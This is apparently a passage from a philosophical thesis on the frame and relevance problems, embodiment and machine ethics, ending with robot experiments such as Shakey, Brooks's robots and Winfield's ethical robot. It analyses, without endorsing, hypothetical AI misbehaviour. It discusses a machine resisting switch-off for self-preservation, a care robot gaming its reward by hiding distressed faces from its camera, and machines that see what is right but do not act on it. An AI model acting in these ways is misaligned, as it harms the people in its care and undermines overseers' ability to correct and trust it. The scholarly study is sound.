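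Wheeler bases his solution to the intra-context problem on crickets. A female cricket finds a mate by walking towards the male's song, a behaviour that the roboticist Barbara Webb modelled in a robot. The eardrum nearer to the sound vibrates more strongly, and the cricket turns to that side. Each ear controls the cricket's movements through a neuron whose activity dies away at a rate that fits the rhythm of the male's song, so a sound with any other rhythm fails to produce the right movements. The cricket therefore never has to examine a sound and dismiss it as irrelevant, whereas Dennett's third robot did this with the implications of its actions. Wheeler calls this arrangement a special-purpose adaptive coupling and argues that its context is built into the way it works.

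The cricket's body only partly explains how she finds the song. She turns the right way because of where her ears are, but she distinguishes the song from other sounds by the timing of two neurons. A microphone and a filter in a box could copy that timing. The mechanism also works because evolution settled what was relevant before the cricket hatched. In reply to a similar worry, Wheeler says that people could acquire couplings of this kind by learning. That may be so, but then an account of that learning has to explain how they come to respond to the right things.

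The body matters more in a robot that Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues described in 1992, whose vision they based partly on a fly's compound eye. The robot travels towards a light while avoiding obstacles. Its main visual sensors detect only motion, so it is blind when it stands still. As it moves, it makes a temporary map of the directions in which obstacles lie, adds the direction of the light, and takes the clear heading closest to the light. It represents an object only as a region to steer away from, without calculating the object's shape or absolute position. Wheeler uses this robot to argue, against Dreyfus, that a machine can have internal representations without falling into the regress, as long as they serve a particular action.

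A hospital robot built on these lines would treat the mourners in the side room as regions to avoid, go around the bed without touching anyone, and leave by the far door. This is excellent performance in the context of delivering medicines, but the robot should have switched to another context.

Wheeler admits that no collection of special-purpose mechanisms seems able to explain such switching. For the inter-context problem he proposes what the philosopher Andy Clark called continuous reciprocal causation, in which each part of a system affects many others and is affected by them, and the parts' roles can change over time. His example is the GasNet, a type of artificial neural network. In most artificial networks, a unit can only excite or inhibit the units it is connected to. Units in a GasNet can also release a simulated gas that spreads through the network and changes how the units it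 reaches respond. Those changes then affect which units release gas next, so a small network can reorganise itself extensively.

There is little evidence for this proposal. Researchers used simulated evolution to produce GasNets that control robots in simple homing and discrimination tasks, and Wheeler himself calls the evidence "far from decisive". Continuous reciprocal causation shows how a system could reorganise itself, but not why the new organisation would suit the new context. Wheeler says that selection or learning would have to tune the system appropriately, so the tuning has to explain the fit. The proposal also doesn't require the tuned system to have a body.

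### Dreyfus's verdict on the robots

Rodney Brooks and many other researchers who built robots without detailed internal models were doing roughly what Dreyfus had recommended. Yet in 2007 Dreyfus declared in the title of a paper that "Heideggerian AI" had failed.

Dreyfus held that all particular skills rest on a general familiarity with the world, which he called background coping. On his account, situations that have mattered to us before remain at the edge of our experience and can draw us away from what we are doing. Part of his complaint was that Wheeler had neglected this, and that any use of representations would bring the relevance problem back. He took his mechanism from the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who found that when an animal learns to respond to a new smell, its brain's activity patterns for everything else change too. Wheeler replied that the brain as Freeman describes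 it is itself a case of continuous reciprocal causation. Dreyfus and Wheeler therefore agree about how people move between contexts, and disagree mainly about whether the same process also explains fluency within one.

The other part of the complaint is more damaging to the project of building such machines. Froese and Ziemke report that Dreyfus thought things could be significant for a machine as they are for us only if its designers included a model of "a body very much like ours", together with motivations like ours. He concluded that there is no chance of building such models. If he is right, the third premise could be true but useless to an engineer, because nobody could meet the condition it sets.

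Froese and Ziemke answer that a model does not have to copy every detail of what it explains. They would look for the simplest organisation that gives a system its own perspective on the world, and they expect to find it in organisms much simpler than humans. This makes the project easier, but it changes the goal. A machine with a bacterium's perspective would have solved some version of the relevance problem, but it would not know what a bereaved family needs.

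### What a history adds

The case for a learning history comes from work on autonomy. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, sets out an analysis by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who asked how far a machine's behaviour is under its own control. She distinguished three aspects of control:

- **Experience:** how far the agent's own past has shaped the mechanisms that produce its behaviour, as opposed to what its makers programmed into it at "birth".
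- **Self-generation:** how far those mechanisms emerge from interactions among the agent's parts instead of following an external design. In a well-known computer simulation, for example, flocks form and steer around obstacles although each simulated bird follows only three simple rules about its neighbours.
- **Reflection:** how far the agent can examine its own mechanisms and change them.

All three come in degrees, so for Boden autonomy does too.

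Learning within a lifetime also makes each machine an individual. Suppose two hospital robots leave the factory with identical software, and one goes to a maternity ward and the other to a hospice. A year later, the maternity robot might carry on when it hears crying behind a door, while the hospice robot might wait. Each robot's behaviour now depends on its past as well as on its present situation and factory settings. No designer had to foresee the difference between the two wards, which is an advantage when the relevant considerations are open-ended.

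However, a robot can have individuality and still judge badly. A year on a badly run ward could teach it to ignore crying altogether. Boden analyses where a machine's behaviour comes from, but leaves open whether that behaviour responds to what is morally relevant.

The history also may not need to be the machine's own. The hospital could copy the hospice robot's software, with everything it has learned, into a new robot on the day it arrives. The new robot would wait outside the door just as the old one does, although it has never worked in a hospice. To respond well now, a machine needs the result of learning, and a copy can have that result without having done the learning itself. A defender's best reply is that the copy will soon go out of date. The hospice will change its routines and admit patients with other customs, and a robot that can't learn will keep responding as if nothing had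 changed. This is a good reply, but it shows only that a machine must be able to keep learning, not that it must have acquired its present understanding by itself, as the premise requires.

Boden's aspects of control also fit awkwardly with the claim that relevance needs a body. Wheeler cites ordinary machine-learning techniques as ways to let experience shape a machine, but many of these run on a computer without a body. On reflection, he thought it at least arguable that the best models still came from classical AI. Its programs manipulate explicit, language-like rules, and Dreyfus thought such programs could never tell what is relevant.

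Wheeler does not think Boden's three aspects amount to full autonomy. He says an agent would also have to form its own plan of life and revise it in light of experience. A machine could probably judge well without that. A hospital robot, for example, does not need its own plan of life to recognise that it should stay out of the side room.

### Whether something has to be at stake

Froese and Ziemke accept that a machine needs a body that acts on its environment and senses the results, but they argue that this is not enough for anything to matter to the machine. They base their argument on the enactive approach in cognitive science, which holds that mind arises from the way living things keep themselves alive.

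Froese and Ziemke give the example of a robot with two extra inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, so an observer might say that it wants to drink. They consider this a metaphor, because the designer chose the inputs and gave them their meaning. They make a similar point about a robot that moves around on a table without stopping or falling off. An experimenter could also require it to stay on the left half of the table and count crossing the middle as a failure, but crossing would make no difference to the robot.

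Froese and Ziemke follow the philosopher Hans Jonas, who located the difference between organisms and robots in how they exist. An organism has to keep working to exist, and it can fail, whereas a robot is the same machine whether it is on or off. Froese and Ziemke turn this idea into two requirements. The first, constitutive autonomy, is that a system continually produces itself under conditions that tend to destroy it. In a living cell, chemical reactions build the membrane, which keeps the reactions going by stopping the chemicals from drifting apart. The second, adaptivity, is that the system can detect when it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and change course in time. Without adaptivity, anything that didn't kill the system would be equally good for it.

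These requirements are meant to answer Wheeler's two problems. A system that produces itself never meets neutral facts that it then has to interpret, because its own survival gives it a context from the beginning. A system that also regulates itself can respond to changes nobody planned for.

This account would make the machines much harder to build. An engineer would have to create conditions in which a self-producing system forms itself, because a system designed directly would get its identity from the engineer. Froese and Ziemke call creating such conditions the "hard problem" of enactive AI. They acknowledge that their central claim does not follow by logical necessity, and they ask readers to judge it by how coherent the resulting theory is.

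A family's grief can matter to a machine in the sense that the machine detects it and changes its behaviour in the right way, or in the sense that the machine has something of its own at stake. The claim is more plausible in the second sense. Froese and Ziemke make a reasonable case that robots have nothing at stake, but the relevance problem is about detecting and responding. They also say that the shortcoming they identify may be unimportant for engineering, since their aim is to understand natural minds.

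Self-maintenance also makes the wrong things relevant, at least at first. A robot whose existence was precarious would have reason to notice a low battery or a wet floor, but it would not have the same reason to notice a grieving family, which poses no threat to it. Most of morality concerns what is good or bad for others, and an organism can regulate itself very well while ignoring them. Froese and Ziemke do not claim that their two requirements are sufficient. They expect enactive theories of emotion and social life to add more, and most of what a machine needs for ethics would have to come from those additions.

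### Cannon's proposal to share our sense of relevance

Cannon applies the enactive approach to ethics. He observes that most work on giving machines human values tries to specify the machine's goal correctly. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, proposes a more careful version, in which the machine is uncertain about what people want and learns about it from their behaviour. Cannon thinks this still makes relevance depend on how someone has defined the problem. He thinks relevance depends instead on what kind of being faces the problem, and concludes that we should build machines that are like us.

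He argues that what a being values depends on what is relevant to it, which in turn depends on the kind of being it is. He adds that similar beings will share values, and concludes that machines similar to humans would share ours. He suggests four features of human cognition as design principles: it is embodied in a physical form, embedded in natural and social surroundings, extended through tools such as smartphones, and enactive, by which he means that it belongs to a precarious living system.

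The step from "values depend on the kind of being" to "similar beings have similar values" is a weak point. If values depend entirely on the kind of being, two beings of exactly the same kind have the same values, but a small difference in kind could still make a large difference in values. A machine with our senses and needs but no childhood, for example, might resemble us in most respects and still value very different things.

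A simpler objection is that humans share a kind of body yet disagree about values constantly and sometimes violently. Cannon concedes this, and mentions nuclear weapons as evidence that similarity guarantees nothing. His best reply is that the aim is for machines to share our problems, not our solutions. Two nurses may disagree about whether to interrupt the family with an urgent message, but both see that there is a question to settle. A robot that recognized the same question would be a great improvement on one that saw only a clear path.

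This reply supports a modest version of the proposal, but noticing is only the first part of moral judgement. A skilled torturer notices pain as well as a doctor does. Philosophers who accept the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, would expect that a machine could also notice pain without having the goal of relieving it.

Cannon acknowledges that a machine more like us would lose some of the advantages of a machine, such as never getting tired. His paper begins with Russell's warning that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't fetch coffee, for example, once it is off. Cannon doesn't mention that a precarious machine that worked to stay in existence would have that reason from the outset, whatever its other goals were.

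### Whether a body makes the problem smaller

The argument so far is that a body lets an agent avoid an impossible search. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, offers a way to check this claim. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, introduces the theory using a salad bar as an example.

Suppose you want the tastiest salad from 30 ingredients. If the taste of a salad were just the sum of its parts, you could go along the bar once and take everything you like. But pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes may each be delicious and taste terrible together. If any combination can have a taste of its own, the only sure method is to consider every combination. For 30 ingredients, each either in the salad or not, there are

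2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823

possible salads, leaving out the empty bowl. At one salad per second, this takes about 34 years. At a billion per second it takes about a second, but 60 ingredients would again take almost 37 years, and 90 would take around 39 billion years. Faster computers do not help for long, because each new ingredient doubles the number of salads.

What an ingredient adds to a salad depends on the other ingredients, just as holism says the force of a reason depends on the other considerations present. Thirty moral considerations that may each be present or absent can likewise combine in about 1.07 billion ways, and if holism is true without limit, each combination could need its own verdict. This would defeat a designer who tried to write a complete table of verdicts. It is less of a problem for an agent in a particular situation, which has to consider only the combination it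 faces. But the agent again faces a huge number of combinations when it has to choose among combinations of its own actions, as in any plan with many steps, or when it doesn't know which considerations are present.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as the square or the cube. Finding the best salad belongs to a class of problems that most computer scientists believe are intractable, although nobody has proved it. Stenseke analyses problems from three traditions in moral philosophy: consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes, deontology, which judges them by duties and rules, and virtue ethics, which he connects with learning. He finds that most of the problems these theories pose are intractable, especially if the agent has to meet the theory's ideal perfectly. Some are undecidable,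 meaning that no algorithm can solve them in every case, however long it runs. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

These results concern worst cases and perfect answers, so they don't rule out a machine that makes good decisions most of the time. Stenseke presents the practical question as a trade-off between finding the best answer and finding one soon enough. A self-driving ambulance, for example, has to decide competently while there is still time to act.

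Giving a program a body by moving it from a desktop computer to a robot does not make an intractable problem tractable. Computer scientists widely accept that any two reasonable models of computation, including neural networks, differ in the time they need by no more than a fixed power. Situatedness and learning do not solve the problem either, because Stenseke lists both among the sources of intractability. An agent in the world has to deal with changing surroundings that it can only partly observe, and learning from examples requires computation of its own.

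Dreyfus could object that a skilled person is not computing anything, so the results do not apply to her. But if people reliably found the best course of action in every case, by whatever means, they would be doing something no known physical device can do efficiently. It is much more likely that they rely on shortcuts and don't always find it.

A body supplies shortcuts by limiting what a robot has to consider. A robot without arms never has to consider lifting anything, and a robot in a corridor can ignore what is happening on other floors. If its limits reduced 30 considerations to 10, the number of combinations would fall from over a billion to 1,024. But the remaining ten may not be the right ones, which is Fodor's objection to rules of thumb in another form. Wheeler raises it against theories on which people cope through limited memory and other mental restrictions, because restrictions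 that apply regardless of context may exclude what is relevant. Evolution fitted the cricket's restrictions well to its needs. The hospital robot's body fits corridors and doorways, so its shortcuts are suited to deliveries and may well leave out the family. Training could also give shortcuts to a system without a body, and complexity theory provides no reason to favour either source.

### Different bodies and digital surroundings

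Very different bodies seem to let their owners pick out what is relevant, which is surprising if relevance depends on the body. Crickets, flies and people all cope with their surroundings, though their limbs and senses have little in common. People who have been blind or paralysed from birth can judge moral questions as well as anyone else.

The best reply is that a body matters to ethical understanding because it makes people vulnerable, not because it has limbs and eyes. People with very different bodies still get hungry, feel pain, depend on others and know that they will die, and these shared vulnerabilities make suffering and loss intelligible to them. This explains what a body contributes to ethics better than any account based on movement or sensors, but it gives little support to robotics as engineers practise it. Arms, wheels and cameras do not make a robot vulnerable in these ways,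 so by this standard most robots are hardly closer to human understanding than a desktop computer.

The demand for physical surroundings faces a different objection. The share-trading program is situated in digital surroundings, and a simulated robot can have a simulated body. If a machine could acquire the background in digital surroundings, it would not need physical ones. Froese and Ziemke report that enactive theorists disagree about whether a computer simulation of a self-maintaining system could itself be self-maintaining, and treat such models as tools for understanding theories rather than as examples of minds.

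A defender of physical surroundings can reply that a simulation contains only what someone put into it. Wheeler observes that AI researchers have generally avoided the relevance problem by working in restricted worlds, where a designer can list every context and everything that might matter in it. A machine trained in a simulated hospital would learn about mourners only if a designer had thought to include them, so the designer would again have decided in advance what could be relevant. This reply is strong when the simulation is small and closed. It is weaker for an agent that works on the open internet or answers messages from the public, because other people keep changing those surroundings and no designer has listed what they contain. Real surroundings are valuable for learning what matters because they are open-ended, and some digital surroundings are open-ended too.

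## Whether a machine that sees what matters would act on it

The four-step argument ends with a machine that can judge what it ought to do. Suppose its third premise is right, and engineers build a care robot with a body, a ward to work in and years of its own experience. One morning the robot is washing a patient who cannot wash himself. He grimaces and starts to pull his arm away. Three separate claims might be true of the robot:

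- It detects that the patient is distressed.
- It treats his distress as a reason, counting it against going on and weighing it against the reasons to finish.
- It is moved by that reason, so that having concluded it should stop, it stops.

The robot might detect the distress but use it only to predict how hard the patient will pull, so that it can tighten its grip. Or it might conclude that it ought to stop, and even tell a nurse so, but keep washing the patient.

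### Intelligence and goals

The best-known reason for distinguishing the claim that a machine sees what matters from the claim that it would act on it is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. One of his examples is an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

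The word "almost" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, and does not imply that they are equally likely or that engineers could easily give a machine the goal they want.

The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone. If Hume was right, the robot's belief that the patient is suffering will not make it stop unless it also has a desire, or something that works like one, for him not to suffer. But Bostrom's thesis could hold even if some moral beliefs do motivate, because a strong enough desire could override them, or a machine could be highly intelligent without ever forming them. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares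 about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. This may well be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence.

Having a body does not change this. A care robot could be excellent at perceiving what is going on in the room, but if its sole final goal were to finish twelve washes by ten o'clock, it would use everything it noticed to meet that goal.

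### Stepping out of the frame

The strongest argument that solving the relevance problem would also improve a machine's goals comes from the debate about whether AI could cause human extinction. The standard case that it could combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept each premise on its own but argue that the two use "intelligence" in different senses, in which case the conclusion does not follow. The claim about control relies on general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, while the orthogonality thesis relies on instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

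Müller and Cannon connect this to the frame problem. A chess program represents nothing beyond the board, however well it plays. To endanger anyone, it would have to consider its electricity supply, its opponent's psychology and the possibility that someone might switch it off. But a machine that can consider things outside the game should also be able to consider whether winning matters. An adult playing a small child may decide to let the child win, or may leave the game because something more important has come up. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can realise what is relevant would fail to realise that reflecting on its goals is relevant too. They think it would be arbitrary to grant a machine the first ability but not the second.

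If they are right, a care robot that had solved the relevance problem could work out that the washing schedule exists for the patients' benefit and that there is little point in keeping to it when a wash terrifies one of them. Michael Cannon, who also proposed building machines that share our sense of relevance, would presumably welcome that result.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goals but thinks it would rarely change them. He explains that a machine needs some standard for deciding whether another goal is better, and until it changes its goal, that standard is the goal it already has. Suppose the robot's final goal is to complete washes, and it considers adopting the patients' comfort instead. It will complete twelve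 washes this morning if it keeps its goal but only nine if it switches, because it will break off three. Judged by the number of washes, switching is worse, so the robot keeps its goal. There are exceptions, such as when a more powerful agent threatens to prevent all washing unless the robot changes its goal.

Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from accepting it. Greater intelligence makes people less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. Müller and Cannon list thoughts that a superintelligent Go program supposedly could not reach, including that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Häggström replies that if "better" means "leads to more wins", the program can consider this thought and correctly reject it. He concedes that this reply is less secure if there are objective moral truths, since "better" could then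 mean something that does not depend on the program's goal.

His reply works well against a machine that has one definite final goal and decides for itself whether to change it. A self-learning robot may be different, because its learning process can change its dispositions without first comparing the old goals with the new ones. Bostrom observes that people often let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know exactly what those values are. A robot that started out pursuing completed washes could drift in the same way towards caring about comfort. But it could also drift in the opposite direction, because feedback would change its goals whether or not it reflected any moral insight. So Müller and Cannon give a good reason to expect that a machine with a human-like sense of relevance could question its goals, but not to expect that it would end up with better ones.

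### Learning ethics along with everything else

The philosopher Peter Railton offers a reason to expect learning to make machines more ethical. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he suggests that there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features. If so, no one could remove an intelligent machine's ethical sensitivity and leave the rest of it intact.

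Part of Railton's case comes from infants, who learn much about people with little explicit teaching. By nine months they can tell what someone is trying to do from the person's behavior, and they later grasp that other people's desires and beliefs differ from their own. At three or four, children question rules from adults in authority if they think the rules are harmful or unfair. Railton thinks the need to predict people drives much of this learning. A care robot that had to predict its patients would likewise need some model of pain, fear and embarrassment, since these explain why a patient pulls his arm away.

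Railton also draws on research showing that psychopaths tend to have problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, including outcomes for themselves. Manipulative people without these problems can do well by exploiting others. But he points out that building a community that shares knowledge takes more than exploiting one. For example, self-driving cars would learn to drive safely much faster if they pooled their data than if each kept its own to gain an advantage.

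The evidence from infants supports the idea of a machine detecting what matters much better than it supports the idea of a machine caring about it. Railton describes how a machine without human feelings could still have a kind of empathy by modeling people's inner states and giving their goals intrinsic weight in its decisions. The need to predict people explains why a machine would learn to model them, but not why it would give their goals any weight.

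The argument from community does better here, because agents that need one another's cooperation have a reason to respect one another's interests. But that reason is weakest when a care robot most needs it, since a man who cannot wash himself has little to offer in return. The findings on psychopaths, which Railton himself calls only suggestive, may not apply to machines. Concern for others and foresight might depend on the same parts of the brain in people, but engineers could build a machine in which they are separate.

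His suggestion also gives the body no special role. He is encouraged by programs that learn the structure of language from large amounts of text, and asks whether similar methods could extract ethically relevant features from human interaction.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung says he thinks that Railton's argument and Müller and Cannon's both fail to refute the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers and give the best answers anyone has ever given about what one ought to do, yet have no motive to act on those answers. Dung argues that to refute the thesis, one would have to show that a machine needs particular goals to have or learn particular abilities. He acknowledges that Railton does not claim that every superintelligence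 would be moral, and takes Railton's view to be that superintelligent machines would acquire moral abilities by default.

Dung's own evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to raise a score called its reward. Systems can become very good at raising almost any score, even one that makes no sense as a goal. Programs trained on video games have learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of playing. If engineers rewarded the care robot for how rarely its camera recorded a distressed face, it might use what it had learned about distress to keep distressed faces out of view, for example by washing patients from behind.

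Dung leaves open whether a machine could learn to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks whatever it was rewarded for. If a robot could learn to function in human life only when its reward depended on cooperating with people, its abilities would limit what goals it could have. The orthogonality thesis would then be less worrying for robots of this kind. Railton's work gives some reason to hope that this is true, but does not establish it.

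### People who know and do not care

Another argument for a link between moral knowledge and motivation makes no claim about learning. Moral internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. If internalism is true, there are objective moral truths, and a superintelligence would know them, then it would be motivated to act on them. Dung, who attributes this argument to earlier work by Häggström, shows that two of its assumptions have plenty of support. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, while about 45% rejected it or leaned against it.

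Dung thinks the argument fails even if all its assumptions are true. He asks us to consider an amoralist, someone who understands morality very well in theory but is completely unmoved by it. An amoralist could be a professor of moral philosophy whose advice is always sound. Internalists usually accept that such people could exist, but deny that they make genuine moral judgements when they talk about right and wrong. If the care robot said that it ought to stop and then went on washing the patient, internalists would likewise deny that it had made a genuine moral judgement, but this would not make the robot stop.

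Weakness of will is more familiar than amoralism. A nurse might see the patient's distress and judge that she ought to stop. Unlike the amoralist, she feels some inclination to do so, but she finishes the wash anyway because her shift ends in five minutes.

The nurse and the professor both have bodies, act in a world that responds to them and have learned from their own experience all their lives. So these three features cannot guarantee that an agent will act on what it sees. Most people do respond when someone is suffering in front of them, as a defender could point out, but their response also depends on inherited social emotions and on how others brought them up. Giving a robot a body and a place on the ward would not be enough to give it either of these.

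### A machine that can decide against morality

Some machine ethicists hope to build a machine that deserves moral praise. Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, argues that any such machine would also have to be able to decide against morality. His example is a maintenance robot that considers using its taser on a drunken colleague who is blocking a doorway. The robot has beliefs at three levels, which for the care robot would be:

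- Belief A: holding the patient's arm down would get the wash finished.
- Belief B: holding it down would be morally wrong.
- Belief C: it is right to accept belief B as a valid judgement on what belief A proposes.

If the robot left the patient's arm alone only to avoid being dismantled, it would behave well but deserve no praise. To deserve praise, it must hold belief C and be able to give it up after reflection. Podschwadek thinks it might find good reasons to do so. Moral rules are incomplete and sometimes inconsistent, and a capable machine would probably notice this soon. It might then improve its rules or improvise, but it might also give moral considerations less priority or abandon them. Manufacturers could try to stop the machine from reflecting on its moral beliefs, though this may not be technically possible. If they succeeded, the robot would be good only in the sense that a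 tool is good at its job.

Podschwadek makes a good case that a praiseworthy machine could reject morality, but he does not show that it is likely to. Most adults could reject morality too, but few do so completely. A hospital also has no particular need for a praiseworthy robot, since the patient would be just as well off with one that stopped because it could not do otherwise.

The argument still poses a problem for anyone who thinks judgement cannot rest on fixed rules. The rule "Always stop when the patient is distressed", for example, gives the wrong answer when the robot is cleaning an infected wound. To avoid such mistakes, the robot must sometimes be able to set its rules aside. Its makers would then have to ensure that it questions whether to stop in a particular case without coming to question whether the patient matters at all, and nobody has shown that they could do this reliably.

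Even belief C would not by itself make the robot let go of the patient's arm. According to Podschwadek, the belief has to combine with something that moves the agent to act, such as a desire or a commitment. He doesn't take a position on what that is.

### Consciousness or the right functions

Some philosophers would say that a robot without consciousness could not really be moved by anything or act for moral reasons. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, contrast this kind of view with functionalism. On what they call the standard view, a moral agent needs rationality, free will or autonomy, and conscious experience. Functionalists require only the right behaviour and reactions. In one influential functionalist version, an agent has to interact with its surroundings, be able to change without direct outside influence, and adapt how it does this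 in light of the results. A robot that learned on the ward could meet all three conditions without ever stopping for a distressed patient, so the conditions leave out most of what matters here. Some philosophers also require moral competence.

Those who think a moral agent must be conscious argue that it needs feelings such as compassion to judge well, and that praise and blame are pointless if it cannot feel pride or shame. Functionalists reply that we never observe other people's experiences directly, and treat them as moral agents because of what they do. A compromise is to keep consciousness in the definition of moral agency but treat any machine that behaves like a moral agent as if it were one. Behdadi and Munthe find the basis for requiring consciousness increasingly questionable, and would rather ask how far we should include machines in practices such as holding someone responsible.

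Recent work has not settled whether moral agency requires consciousness or a body. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites Semler's argument that the core capacities for moral agency do not require conscious experience. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) leaves open whether full moral agency needs consciousness or a body. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) holds that consciousness does not exist apart from embodiment, though it is about how people should treat AI systems, not whether those systems can act morally. If that were right and moral agency required consciousness, a moral agent would need a body for reasons unrelated to the relevance problem. But both claims are controversial, and even together they would not show that having a body is enough for moral agency.

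*Robots and AI are not one moral category* (Küçükkuncular, 2026) takes a more practical view of the body. A robot can collide with people, restrain them or touch them against their will, however simple its software is. People also tend to attribute a mind to a robot because of cues such as its gaze and touch. Küçükkuncular therefore distinguishes between the quality of a system's ethical reasoning, its behaviour in a real setting, and the arrangements for holding someone responsible. A care robot with a gentle touch and an attentive gaze might convince patients and staff that it cares about them even though it would not stop when it should. Having a body would then make the robot's failures more harmful and might also make them harder to predict.

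### What the frame-problem argument supports

The frame-problem argument supports the claim about detection more than it supports the other two. If the third premise is right, a body, a situation and a history of learning would help the robot notice distress that nobody had told it to look for.

The argument gives weaker support to the claim that the robot would treat distress as a reason. If holism is true, distress that is usually a reason to stop washing a patient may be no reason to stop when he is crying because a song on the radio reminds him of his wife. A robot that already gave weight to his interests would need to tell such cases apart, but a robot could also learn to do so just to predict when he would struggle, without giving his interests any weight.

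The argument does not support the claim that the robot would be moved by what it sees. Dreyfus's followers might object that seeing what matters cannot be separated from being moved by it. On his account, the background includes concerns as well as skills, so a good nurse sees the patient's distress as a call to stop and needs no further motive. This may describe good nurses accurately, but it assumes that the nurse already cares about her patients, and the argument does not explain how a machine would come to care. Depending on what its training rewarded, a robot could learn from years on the ward to stop when a patient is distressed, or to treat his distress as a delay to minimize.

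## Experiments with robots

Roboticists have been testing parts of the frame-problem argument since the 1960s, mostly without thinking about ethics. Their robots have had bodies and have usually had to cope with real surroundings, but few have kept learning from their own experience. The results are therefore better evidence about embodiment and situatedness than about self-learning.

### Shakey and Brooks's robots

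Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a wheeled robot, in the late 1960s. It moved around a few tidy rooms containing large blocks and stored a symbolic description of the rooms and blocks. Its planning program used the description to break each task into steps. Whenever Shakey or a block moved, the program had to revise the description, and all this computation made the robot very slow.

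In the 1980s Rodney Brooks of MIT built robots without an internal description of the world. He thought the world was "its own best model" because it is always up to date. His robots ran on layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors almost directly to movement. One robot, Allen, had a ring of twelve sonar sensors, and its lowest layer moved it away from anything that came close. With only that layer running, Allen stayed in the middle of a room until someone approached, then moved away. Higher layers made it wander or head for distant places, while the lowest layer kept it clear of obstacles on the way.

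If someone had put a chair in its path, Shakey would have had to record the chair's position and reconsider any plan that assumed the path was clear. Allen would have turned when its sonar echo came back sooner. The logical frame problem does not arise for a robot like Allen, because it stores no facts that could go out of date.

Another of Brooks's robots, Herbert, searched the offices of the MIT laboratory for empty soda cans and carried them away. It had 15 simple behaviours and kept no information for longer than two seconds. Its performance in busy, untidy rooms was impressive, but its designers had already decided that cans mattered and built that decision into its behaviours. Herbert would not have distinguished a can that someone was keeping as a souvenir from any other can.

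Layered control did not scale to open-ended tasks for two reasons. A robot that responds only to what it senses now can't follow an instruction such as "bring the medicine back when the family has left", which requires remembering something out of view. Also, a designer who adds a behaviour has to work out how to handle its conflicts with the others. Fifteen behaviours form 105 pairs, but a thousand would form 499,500. Few of these pairs would conflict, but the designer would still have to find them, much as researchers of Shakey's generation had to write out what each action left unchanged.

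Brooks compared his robots with insects. In the 1990s he and Lynn Andrea Stein built Cog, a humanoid robot that they hoped would pick up common sense by interacting with people and objects. Work on Cog had stopped by 2003.

Experiments with Allen and Herbert support the idea that real surroundings can replace stored knowledge, but only for things that sensors can detect at the moment of acting. Many moral considerations depend on facts that sensors cannot detect at that moment, such as who owns a can or that someone died behind a closed door an hour ago.

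### Winfield's ethical robot

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two efforts to give real robots even limited moral principles: the Andersons' work and an earlier experiment by Winfield's group. That experiment, described in *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014), took the opposite approach to Brooks by giving a robot a simulation of itself and its surroundings. The robot uses the simulation to predict the consequences of each available action for itself and anyone nearby.

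Imagine that the robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The robot scores the danger of each outcome from 0, which is safe, to 10, which is fatal. A slow collision scores 4. Winfield and colleagues give these scores for four possible actions:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
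| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide before the person reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If every action leaves the person equally safe, the robot does whatever is safest for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous for the person. Here it moves forward and to the right and accepts a collision, although it would have been perfectly safe standing still.

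The experiment used small wheeled robots in an arena measuring 220 by 180 centimetres, with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. One robot, A, had the simulation and the rule, and another, H, stood in for a human. H could not detect the hole, but it swerved when something came close, so A could keep it out of the hole by getting in its way. A tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and a laptop ran the simulation at about 600 times real speed. A had half a second between decisions, enough to simulate about 300 seconds. It simulated each action ten seconds ahead, so it could consider about 30 actions per decision.

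Dennett's second robot was still deducing consequences when the bomb went off. A avoided this problem because its designers had limited it to 30 single moves and a few robots. Planning even two moves ahead would have given it 30 × 30 = 900 options. Simulating ten seconds of each would have taken 9,000 seconds, thirty times the 300 seconds it had.

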